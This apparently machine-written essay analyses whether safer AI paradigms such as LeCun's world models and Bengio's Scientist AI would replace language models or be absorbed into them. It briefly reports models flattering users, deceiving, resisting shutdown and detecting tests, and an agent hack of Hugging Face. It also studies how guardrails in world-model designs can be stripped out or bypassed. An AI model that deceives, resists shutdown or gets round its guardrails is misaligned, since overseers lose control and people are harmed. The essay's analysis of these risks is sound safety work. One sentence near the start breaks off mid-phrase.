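# The risk that a safer AI paradigm adds a second frontier instead of replacing the first

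## The bet on a safer kind of AI and the ways it can fail

Today's leading AI systems are based on scaled language models, which are large neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further with rewards. Some researchers think this way of building AI is dangerous and want to replace it with another paradigm, which would have its own training objective, architecture and research community. They are betting that a safer paradigm will draw developers away from language models once it works well enough.

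The bet can fail if developers take the useful parts of the new paradigm, combine them with language models, and leave out whatever made the new paradigm safer. Language models would then be more capable than if nobody had tried to replace them. In AI, the frontier means the most capable systems at a given time and the line of development that produces them. An alternative that keeps supplying language models with useful parts is a second frontier, which its inventors would have added while trying to replace the first.

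### How developers train language models, and what critics fear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes AI development as a series of stages. In pre-training, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Each time the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to a particular task.

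In post-training, developers then train the base model on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards can come from human raters or from automatic checks that mathematics or code is correct. Anthropic outlines the same process for Claude Mythos 5, its June 2026 model. It says it pre-trained the model on public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models, then used "substantial post-training" to make it an assistant that fits a written set of values.

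The next stage, before release and later updates, is integration. Developers connect one or more models to other software, such as filters, a web browser, a memory, or code that lets the model plan and act over many steps, which makes the system an agent. Companies therefore routinely add components from elsewhere to their language-model products, and a team that invents a good component for another kind of AI should expect these companies to consider it.

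*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages of training can produce implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in what the system states. A network trained to imitate human writing, it says, may pick up the drives expressed there, including the drive to stay alive. In its view, reinforcement learning from human ratings makes this worse because it selects outputs for their effect on the person rating them. As evidence, the paper cites experiments in which models flattered users, deceived, resisted shutdown or noticed that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, though it judged that the systems of that time could not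 yet escape human control.

### The main alternatives

The best-known alternative is the world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says that if a system can predict what the world will be like after an action, "you can use that for planning" (Brown University, 2026). People use the term loosely. O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that some companies want world models for robots and others for interactive video games.

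LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, which promises systems that are "controllable and safe". In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted safety by design with safety by fine-tuning, in his view the only kind language models have. He considers them intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*. Yet he does not fear catastrophe. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames leaky test environments for recent incidents such as the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. AMI Labs has raised S$1.3 billion, according to Singapore EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*. A donor worried about extinction should not assume that every builder of an alternative would hold back a useful component for safety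 reasons.

Brain-like learning means copying how brains learn and form motives, in the hope that the resulting machine could acquire something like human social instincts. This approach may not stay separate from language models. *My research agenda and work*, an alignment researcher's statement of plans, predicts "loosely brainlike" AI in the form of language models with human-like additions.

Researchers working on formally verified agents aim to prove mathematically, before anyone runs the system, that it will follow a stated specification. Some are still trying to work out what an agent is and what anyone could prove about one.

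Honest predictors are AI systems that answer questions about the world and have no goals of their own. The leading example is Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would learn to estimate what is true. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the Montreal organisation LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists.

### The reasoning behind the bet

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

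1. Language models will become dangerous as they grow more capable, and the methods for making them safe will not keep up.
2. Some other design avoids the danger because of how it works, without relying on correction afterwards.
3. Researchers can make that design good enough, and soon enough, for the jobs developers want done.
4. Developers switch to it.
5. Having switched, they stop advancing language models.

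The last step, that companies stop training larger language models, is easy to leave out. A company that adopts the new design but keeps training them has completed the first four steps without removing any of the original danger.

Not every version needs all five. A research proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Synthesizing standalone world models*|

One proposal aims to build world models that are powerful and easy to interpret. They are meant to help us get out of the present danger whether or not any developer switches to a safer kind of AI.

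In 2025 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed a version of the bet that requires less of the alternative. Demski argues that frontier laboratories need another technology to switch to, because having one makes it easier to take warning signs of misalignment (a system's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend) seriously. Without one, a laboratory that gets a frightening test result can only halt its business or explain the result away. Demski allows for several routes to an alternative, including small changes to present systems, scaling up an existing mathematical theory of agents called infra-Bayesianism, and starting from scratch. To test progress, Demski proposes taking published demonstrations of unsafe behaviour and building a system that does better on several of the same measures without gaming them. Other researchers doubted that anything so different could be made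 competitive.

Invented numbers can illustrate Demski's mechanism and how absorption could undo it. Suppose a laboratory values continuing with language models at 100 and would lose 200 if they proved badly misaligned. If its only other choice is to stop, which is worth 0, it stops when it puts the chance of that loss above 50%. If it also has an alternative worth 70, with switching costs of 10, it switches when it puts the chance above 20%. But if the laboratory can also put parts of the alternative into its language models, the value of continuing rises. If it rises to 120, the threshold for switching becomes 30%. If it rises to 160, the threshold returns to 50%, and the laboratory is as reluctant to heed a warning as it was before the alternative existed, but its language models are now stronger.

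### Differential technological development

The bet is one case of differential technological development, a broader strategy that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the original passage. Bostrom claims that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. To make that order safer, he argues, they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all any that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

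Nielsen thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be worth having, like a lock that won't stop a determined burglar. The larger problem is deciding which technologies count as protective. Even a shield against nuclear missiles could make its owner more willing to strike first. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, arguing that it would help with other risks such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now.

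Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the strategy works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. A new AI paradigm is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, so its supporters have to show what it will do to the systems already in use, rather than just call it safer.

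### Four outcomes

Imagine that a small group designs a safer agent around a new memory module. The module can store months of notes and is useful because it finds the right one immediately. It also makes the agent safer by requiring a person to read and approve each note before the agent may act on it.

Replacement is the outcome in which companies adopt the whole agent, including its approval rule, and stop advancing language models because the agent has taken over the models' role.

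Absorption happens when developers build parts of the alternative into language-model systems. For example, a company might connect the module to its existing agent, then turn off the rule requiring approvals because waiting for them slows everything down. Nobody reads the notes, and the agent can now pursue a project for months, when it used to lose track after a few days.

The safer paradigm can also keep advancing alongside language models. Suppose hospitals buy the safer agent because they like the approval rule, and the income pays for a better module every year. Language-model companies copy each new version. The safer paradigm is then a second frontier, a separate line of capability progress that also keeps improving language models. This differs from absorption, in which language models improve once, from a single borrowed module.

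Developers may also ignore the module entirely if it turns out to be slow outside the laboratory. The money would then be lost, along with some years that the researchers could have spent making language models safer.

How bad absorption is depends on separability, which is how easily someone can use the useful part of a design without the part that makes it safe. Separability is high if the module retrieves notes just as well with the approval rule off. It is low if retrieval depends on labels that people write as they approve each note, because a company that drops the rule then loses the speed as well. A capabilities externality is any increase in what AI systems can do that results from safety research, such as the language-model agent's ability to carry out months-long projects. Its size depends on the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would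 have without a given piece of work. A company that was three months from finishing a similar module of its own gains three months.

Absorption can also improve safety, because a company may take the safety component. It might copy the approval rule but not the memory, which would make its language-model agent easier to supervise. Sandberg defines a substitute technology as one that delivers the same benefits as a risky technology with less risk, as replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals did. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. The full bet is on a substitute, but a proposal that fails as a substitute may still succeed as a safety technology. Bengio and colleagues plan for both, since they want their predictor to do scientific work and also to serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

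Installing a safety component does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks, lagged for years in applying them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

### What a decision-maker has to answer

Someone deciding whether to fund, join or publish work on an alternative faces these questions, in this order:

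1. Could the alternative displace language models, or is some form of absorption the most it can hope for?
2. Which of its parts could developers take without the safety? The answer may differ for world models, brain-like learning, formal methods and Scientist AI.
3. Would developers have reached those parts anyway, and how much later?
4. Taking the chance of replacement together with the harm and the good that absorption could do, does the work lower risk on balance?
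5. If the work goes ahead, which results should its authors publish, to whom, and when?

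## Whether the alternative could displace language models

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research immediately doubted Demski's proposal to give frontier laboratories another technology to switch to. He thought it would be very hard to make a safer paradigm competitive enough, and that other ways of reducing risk looked more achievable. He accepted that the most powerful systems may not be a simple extension of today's, but doubted that anyone could steer whatever comes next towards something both quite different and safer.

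### Safer technologies that won

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, saw a general pattern in such plans. A technology harms the public, but anyone who gives it up loses a great deal. Reformers then try to develop a second technology that does the same job on different principles, without the harm but slightly less competitively. Gietelink Oldenziel argued that these reformers overestimate how much influence people have over the course of technology. He thought it usually does more good to reduce the harm of the existing technology, add safeguards, or regulate or ban it.

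He accepted that safer technologies sometimes win, but attributed this to ordinary market advantage. His example was the plastic billiard ball, which replaced ivory ones. As he recalled, it was developed partly to save elephants, but it took over because it was far cheaper. If he is right, a funder should ask whether a customer with no interest in safety would buy the new AI system.

Other participants offered counterexamples. Early industrial chemists knew only one or two ways to make explosives, and armies used unstable explosives because they had nothing better. As chemists invented more kinds, they found some that were both stable and effective. Governments have also phased out useful products, including leaded petrol, asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals, after learning that they were harmful.

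These cases show that safer technologies can replace dangerous ones, but they did so for different reasons. An army that stores unstable explosives loses its own soldiers, so it has its own reason to switch. The makers of leaded petrol mostly harmed other people, and governments had to stop them. An AI catastrophe would also fall mostly on people outside the company that caused it. A company that switched alone would bear the whole burden of switching but remove only part of the danger, since its competitors would carry on.

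### What renewable energy displaced

Gietelink Oldenziel thought solar power was the best candidate for an example of a deliberate switch to a safer technology, but said it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy and doubted that subsidies had made much difference. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the strategy had worked quite well. He said renewables had reached about 40% of energy production in the European Union, and he expected solar power and batteries to replace much of fossil-fuel production in the long run. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the 40% figure covered only electricity, and that he had been talking about all energy use worldwide.

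Habryka's case has since become stronger for electricity. In April 2026, wind and solar generated more of the world's power than gas for the first time, according to a headline on Hacker News, *In a first, wind and solar generated more power than gas globally* (2026). But that figure, too, leaves out the fuel people burn directly in vehicles, boilers and furnaces, and it doesn't measure how much the new supply reduced the burning of gas or coal.

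The sociologist Richard York, in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), estimated how much less fossil energy a country used for each extra unit it got from other sources. He used data from up to 132 countries between 1960 and 2009, and controlled for national income and, in some versions, for factors such as urbanisation. A result of 1 would mean that alternatives replaced fossil fuels one for one, and 0 would mean that countries simply added them on top. For electricity he found 0.08 to 0.09, so a country needed 11 to 13 extra units of non-fossil electricity to displace one unit of fossil electricity. For energy as a whole he found 0.13 to 0.22.

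Wind, solar and other non-hydro renewables had no measurable effect on fossil-fuel electricity, though York cautioned that countries had built too little of them by then to judge confidently. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, a later study of 146 countries, extends the period to 2021 and again finds that alternatives only partly displace fossil fuels.

York suggested that existing infrastructure and the fossil-fuel industry's political power kept the old system in place. He concluded that a direct restraint such as a carbon tax would probably do more than expanding the alternatives. He told the BBC in *Fossil fuels* that "we need actively to suppress fossil fuels if we want to remove them".

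A similar measure for AI would be the number of tasks language models lose for each task the alternative takes on. If it were 0.1, an alternative that did 100 million tasks would take 10 million from language models, and the other 90 million would be new uses of AI. Language-model companies would keep most of their income and could go on training. The figure could even be negative, with language models gaining work because of the alternative. A component from a new AI system might well make a language model more useful, whereas a solar panel doesn't make a coal plant more efficient.

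### Whether language models will stall

An alternative that can't beat language models now might still replace them if they stopped improving. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In November he repeated that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence (Sina, 2026, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*).

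The November claim leaves out much of current practice, since developers also train models on images and audio. LeCun made a broader argument in Seoul in October. According to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he said language models absorb knowledge well from text, pictures and video but don't reliably grasp cause and effect in the physical world. He noted that AI can prove theorems, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training. He added that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports his explanation that predicting the next word works well where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, but most information in the real world is far less predictable.

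Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, developers may have little reason to abandon language models. At the same event he said that AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That exception is large because a model would need software skills to break into computers or help build its successor, and customers pay for those skills. A language model that never learns to do physical tasks could still be as dangerous as supporters of the bet fear.

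The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that deep learning, the method behind language models, needs far more data than a person does to develop a given ability, and that it then learns something close to the shallowest skill that fits the data. He therefore doubts that current methods could produce an AI that kills everyone, even if AI systems improved those methods as far as possible.

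But developers have already used training to fix one practical weakness of language models. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in an April 2026 interview with Bengio that the models of a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. He said they needed a lot of extra training before they could take useful actions. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were capable enough to hack Hugging Face. The need for so much training fits Ruthenis's complaint about data, but it also suggests that developers can overcome some weaknesses by paying for more training.

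LeCun has also raised the possibility that the money will run out. In June 2026 he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI laboratories raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). But a laboratory losing money at today's prices could also break even by making its models cheaper to run.

A crash is still possible, because companies can spend more on the next model than they earn from the last. It would probably slow work on language models, but investors who had just lost money on AI might not pay for an unproven alternative. The models that companies had already trained would also still exist and be cheap to run.

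Falling costs would also create a timing problem for anyone building an alternative. Suppose a team needs two years to match today's language models at today's cost. If the cost of running language models fell by 90% each year, by then language models would do the same work for a hundredth of today's cost.

The poor state of household robots gives LeCun's argument some support, but a developer can fill a gap without replacing the whole system. In October 2026 Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's own company, proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, according to 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, and developers usually build them on top of a language model. If language models did stall at perception or physical action, their developers would have more reason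 to buy or copy the missing part, so they could absorb the alternative instead of being replaced by it.

### Which companies would switch

Even a design that works needs a company willing to adopt it. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Bengio said he expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a language model built with the same resources, because it would reason better. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would surely be investing more in the idea if that were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that leading companies are so focused on short-term survival that they consider only small changes to their current methods. He said they could afford to try something different, but it would also take people, code and attention.

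Wiblin suggested that a company's willingness to bet on a new design depends on its competitive position. If Anthropic or OpenAI moved 20% of its staff to a design that failed, it would fall behind its main competitor. A company already behind in language models has less to lose, and might bet on a design that could suddenly put it ahead. Bengio called this plausible, though neither named a company that might try it.

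A lagging company can accept much longer odds on a new design than the leader can. Suppose a design gives the company that adopts it a 60% chance of dominating the market if it works, but ruins the company if it fails. A leader with a 45% chance of dominating through language models should switch only if it thinks the design is more than 75% likely to work. A company with only a 3% chance should switch if it thinks the design is more than 5% likely to work. If both companies put the likelihood between 5% and 75%, only the lagging one should switch.

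If a lagging company's bet on a safer paradigm fails, the leaders carry on as before. If it succeeds, they still have their language models but face a strong new rival. They can copy what works in its product and train harder to catch up. The lagging company might also keep language models of its own. Its success would add a competitor at the frontier without removing one, and could speed up the race that supporters of the bet hoped to end.

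Bengio has tried to make switching to Scientist AI cheap. It would reuse the networks, training methods and most of the data behind language models, and he expects it to cost about as much to run. But he estimates that training a full-scale version from scratch would take billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has. Wiblin also notes that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match.

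The closer a design is to a language model, the easier it is for a company to adopt, but also to take apart. For example, one participant in the discussion of Demski's proposal expected that a version of infra-Bayesianism that could realistically compete with language models would end up as a change to how developers fine-tune language-model agents.

Bengio expects companies to adopt his predictor first as a guardrail, because they could add it without overhauling their systems. Wiblin reckoned that building a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing needed. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thinks a specialised one could use less. He hopes that adopting the guardrail would allow time to build the full system. Meanwhile, companies would have absorbed a safety component and would keep developing the agents it checks.

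He would also like a coalition of governments to fund advanced AI, partly because safety benefits everyone and a company racing its competitors has little reason to pay for it. Governments might accept a risk that a leading company would refuse. But unless the coalition also got companies to stop advancing language models, its system would be one more competitor.

### When replacement is plausible

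Replacement could come about through the market or through law.

To displace language models, the alternative would have to beat them at the work that pays for their development, such as writing software, and by enough to justify the cost of switching. Being better at controlling robots would not be enough. It would be competing with the language models on sale when it is ready, which will probably be better and cheaper than today's. It would also have to beat a language model that incorporates its best parts. If that combination works better than the alternative alone, companies have every reason to build the combination.

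Researchers can test some of this before anyone pays for a full-scale system. Bengio plans to train small models with his method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. A funder could also ask for a comparison with an ordinary model that includes the new design's most useful component. If that model performs as well as the new design, developers of ordinary models could probably gain the same advantage easily by adopting the component.

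A weaker alternative could still displace language models if the law limited the training of more powerful ones. Companies would lose the option they now prefer, and the alternative would only have to be good enough for governments and customers to accept the loss. Bengio argues that a competent and demonstrably safe system would make such rules easier to pass, because governments now fear that restricting their own companies will give others the advantage. He would still want regulation even then, since some companies would go on using dangerous methods. The limit would have to bind companies in every country able to train such models. It would also have to cover systems that combine language models with parts of the alternative, or companies could comply by adding those parts to their language models.

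Such a law might come suddenly, for example after a serious accident, and a safer design that was nearly ready could then matter a great deal. That is a reason to fund one even before such a law exists. But until there is a law, or a design that outperforms language models even after they adopt its best parts, a funder should expect a successful alternative to be absorbed into language models or become a second frontier more often than it replaces them.

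## World models: what language-model developers can take from them

Researchers have already applied the training method behind LeCun's world models to language models, with his help. They left out the part of his design that he relies on for safety.

### How LeCun's design works

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Suppose a robot has to clear a glass from a table. It would go through these steps:

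1. An encoder turns the camera image into a representation, a list of numbers describing the scene. The numbers might record where the glass is and leave out the pattern on the tablecloth.
2. A planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A predictor, which is the world model itself, estimates the representation that would follow each action. In symbols, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), where s[t] is the representation at step t and a[t] is the action at that step.
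4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The planner changes the actions to bring the total down, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and starts over.

Control engineers have long planned this way. LeCun's version differs mainly in that the machine learns the predictor and part of the cost function from data.

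The cost has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The intrinsic cost, IC, is hard-wired, and designers would use it to set the machine's basic drives and guardrails. LeCun suggests guardrails such as a high cost for being near extreme heat or wielding dangerous tools. The critic, TC, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun says neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the machine might then drift towards bad behaviour.

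### Why the machine predicts representations

LeCun trains the encoder and predictor with a method called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The machine sees one part of its data, x, such as the start of a video, and has to predict another part, y, such as what happens next. Its error is

E = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z))

Enc is the encoder, D measures the distance between two representations, and z stands for whatever x doesn't reveal. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, z might record whether the car goes left or right. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to make E small. When the machine is learning to plan, the predictor also receives the action.

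An encoder could make E zero by giving every input the same representation, but the machine would then learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun prevents it by adding terms to the objective that keep the representations varied and informative.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun explains why he avoids predicting raw data. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for the next frame of a video, which contains countless details that the earlier frames don't determine. A model that predicts representations can leave those details out. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

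### Taking the predictor without the guardrails

LeCun's safety claim depends on the cost module and the planner, which check a plan against the guardrails before the machine acts. The encoder and predictor supply the knowledge that makes a plan work. The error E does not include the cost, so a developer can train and use the encoder and predictor without writing any guardrails. Separability is therefore very high, as it was for the memory module that worked just as well with the approval rule off.

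A developer could keep LeCun's planner and drop the guardrails. LeCun defines the intrinsic cost as a weighted sum of separate terms, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, so the developer can delete the terms that penalise danger and keep the ones that reward finishing the job. Language-model developers may not need his planner, though. He told Manyika that some systems already have a language model produce many candidate answers and a separate network pick the best.

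LeCun's own design also lets some actions bypass the guardrails. Planning is slow, so he proposes training a faster module, called a policy, to copy the planner's actions. The policy chooses actions directly from the encoder's output, without using the world model or the cost. It would probably stay within the guardrails in situations like those it was trained on, but nothing would check its actions in unfamiliar ones. This is close to the safety by fine-tuning that he criticises in language models.

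### JEPA inside language models

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, added the method to ordinary language models. They used pairs of texts that express the same thing in two ways, such as a description in plain English and the matching computer code. They kept the usual training on predicting the next word and added a second term:

L = L(next word) + λ × D(Pred(Enc(description)), Enc(code))

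λ sets the weight of the second term. The language model serves as both encoder and predictor. This isn't a world model in LeCun's full sense, because it has no actions, planner or cost module. The second term is used only during training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several small models five times each, with and without the JEPA term, and report these average accuracies:

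| Task | Model | Without JEPA | With JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text-search patterns from descriptions | Llama 3.2, 1B | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Answering factual questions | Llama 3.2, 1B | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 69.4% | 70.5% |
| School mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| School mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 13.9% | 15.0% |

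The gain is large on the first task, where the description and the pattern mean the same thing, and small on the others. The researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and then searched 20 combinations of extra settings for JEPA, so some of the smaller gains may come from the additional tuning. They also found gains in models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier systems.

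The second term roughly doubled the computing needed for training, but leaving it out of three-quarters of the batches cut the extra computing to about 25%. With the same amount of computing, this version reached 73% on the search-pattern task, compared with 64% for the version that used the term in every batch. A frontier developer could try the method without changing much else.

*Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026), by the same three researchers, starts from the hypothesis that a language model's representations follow a nearly straight path over short stretches of text. They use this idea to build a JEPA-style training term, which is meant to help the model learn more from the same data. Ruthenis complained that deep learning needs too much data. If this method works at scale, an idea from the alternative paradigm will have helped fix a weakness that was supposed to hold language models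 back.

*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds a memory that stores training pairs and retrieves relevant ones as extra training examples. It beat LLM-JEPA on all four datasets tested. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) extends the method to diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. All of this work uses the training objective without the guardrails. If the gains carry over to large models, world-model research will have become a second frontier.

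JEPA works much less well when it replaces next-word prediction. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained one JEPA on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 English sentences, using similar methods. The image model learned steadily, but the text model became unstable, its representations collapsed, and it did poorly on other tasks. The same happened with five different samples of text.

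Dinh and Vo's explanation is that a sentence with a gap usually has several good completions. In "she put the cup on the ___", the gap could be "table", "shelf" or "floor". A language model can give each word a probability. A JEPA that has to predict a single representation, and is trained to minimize its squared error, does best by predicting the average of the three, which may not correspond to any of them. It can also reduce its error by giving the three words similar representations, which removes the distinction it was supposed to learn. Dinh and Vo point out that LLM-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA both keep ordinary language training alongside the JEPA term.

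Their models were small, and they don't rule out a JEPA for text that represents several possible completions at once. For now, though, JEPA can improve a language model at some tasks but can't replace it. Developers can therefore already absorb JEPA into their language models, and text is the domain where replacing those models would matter most.

### Encoders for images, video and robots

Developers can also reuse a trained encoder. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video. When Meta's researchers connected it to a language model, the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of about its size. They also trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video and used it to plan the movements of robot arms, which picked up and moved objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

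The robot experiment comes closer to LeCun's full design than the language-model version does, because it includes a planner and the language-model version had none. But its cost function only measured the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of a picture showing the goal. That was enough to move a cup, and the researchers didn't need to write a cost for hurting someone.

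A later system, VL-JEPA, changes the vision-language model itself. It predicts a representation of the answer and turns that representation into words only when someone needs them. In a comparison using the same vision encoder and data, it did better than a model trained to predict words, with half as many trainable parameters. VL-JEPA is an alternative to one kind of language model, but its advantage is efficiency, and it has no guardrails either.

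AMI Labs' co-founder Pascale Fung argued at a conference in July 2026 that such models are smaller, faster and less easily confused by noise than models that generate every pixel. According to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026), she showed results from a test of intuitive physics on which generative models scored no more than 55.6%, people were nearly perfect, and JEPA models fell in between. Some of her other comparisons used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since. If it hasn't, language-model developers have a clear reason to adopt the encoder.

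### Learned simulators as training grounds

A world model can also give another AI a place to practise. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. Its agent then practised inside the simulation, where it received rewards for completing tasks. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training.

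Google DeepMind has also combined learned simulators with language models. Its Genie 3 turns a written description into a three-dimensional world that a user can move around in. SIMA 2, an agent built on the language model Gemini, can follow instructions in worlds that Genie 3 has just created. SIMA 2 can also improve through practice, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts.

Genie 3 and Dreamer 4 both generate what the player would see, so neither is a JEPA, and Fung puts Genie in the rival camp. These projects don't show developers adopting LeCun's design, but they do show how a world model can help produce a more capable language-model agent. The agent can then act without the world model, rather than using it to check its actions.

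Practising in a simulation is safer because the agent's early mistakes don't hurt anyone. Developers could also use generated worlds to test how an agent behaves when it has a chance to do harm. But a company can use the simulator for training without building any of those tests.

### Whether designers can write the costs

LeCun answers worries about control by saying that a machine built his way would be safe by construction. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares it to aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that future systems could check safety constraints before acting. He conceded that this won't be simple but considers it a problem that engineers can solve, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026).

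Checking a plan before acting on it is an advantage if the check works. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* suggests that explicit plans could also make the machine easier to understand. But it notes that LeCun did not specify the guardrail costs, which are the hardest part to write.

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a box in 60 seconds down a busy aisle, with a 10% chance of hitting a worker, or in 90 seconds by a longer route with no chance of hitting anyone. The robot scores each route by adding the time in seconds to a penalty multiplied by the predicted chance of a collision, then takes the route with the lower score. If the predictions are correct, it takes the safe route only when the penalty is above 300. If the predictor wrongly puts the chance of a collision in the busy aisle at 1%, the penalty has to be above 3,000. A fixed rule against any plan with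 more than a 5% chance of a collision would remove the need to choose a penalty, but the robot would still take the busy aisle because the predicted chance is only 1%.

The planner makes such errors more likely to matter because it compares many plans and picks the one that scores best, so it tends to favour plans whose dangers the predictor has underestimated. Predictors are also still unreliable. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's own circle in May found current models brittle.

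The guardrails also depend on what information the encoder keeps. A designer can't write "high cost if someone is in pain" without knowing which of the learned numbers indicate pain. Those numbers can change meaning as the encoder keeps learning, while the guardrail is supposed to stay fixed. The encoder might also discard a detail that is hard to predict but matters for safety, such as a child's sudden movement. As a partial remedy, LeCun's paper suggests also training the system to predict chosen facts about the world, so that the representation has to contain them. One of those facts could be whether a person is within reach. For harder concepts such as deception, the system would need reliable examples to learn from, and a learned detector can be wrong in the same ways as the ratings that developers use to train language models.

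Even fixed terms may vary in their effect, because in LeCun's design a module called the configurator adjusts their weights (u₁, u₂ and so on) to suit the task. A guardrail whose weight falls to nearly zero restrains almost nothing, so designers would have to prevent the configurator from changing some weights. The drives themselves can also be dangerous. LeCun suggests that a robot might find human praise rewarding, but rewarding a machine for praise can also teach it to flatter people, one of the faults that Bengio and colleagues blame on training with human ratings.

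LeCun's account of recent accidents points to the same difficulty. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed the Hugging Face hack on leaky test environments and also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". A machine that minimises a cost function also does exactly what its designers asked, so it will cause harm if they left something important out of that function.

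His claim is most believable for narrow physical jobs. Engineers can measure a robot arm's force, temperature and distance from a worker, and test the limits they set. The claim is much weaker for an agent that writes software, sends messages and manages other agents, because no sensor measures whether the agent is misleading someone. To displace language models, world models would have to take over that sort of work, where cost functions are hardest to write.

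### What a safety-motivated contributor adds

LeCun told Forlini that he doesn't expect a catastrophe, so preventing one isn't why he is building world models. His investors are mostly looking for a return. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) lists Nvidia, Toyota Ventures and Samsung among the backers who put $1.03 billion into the company. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) values it at $3.5 billion before that investment.

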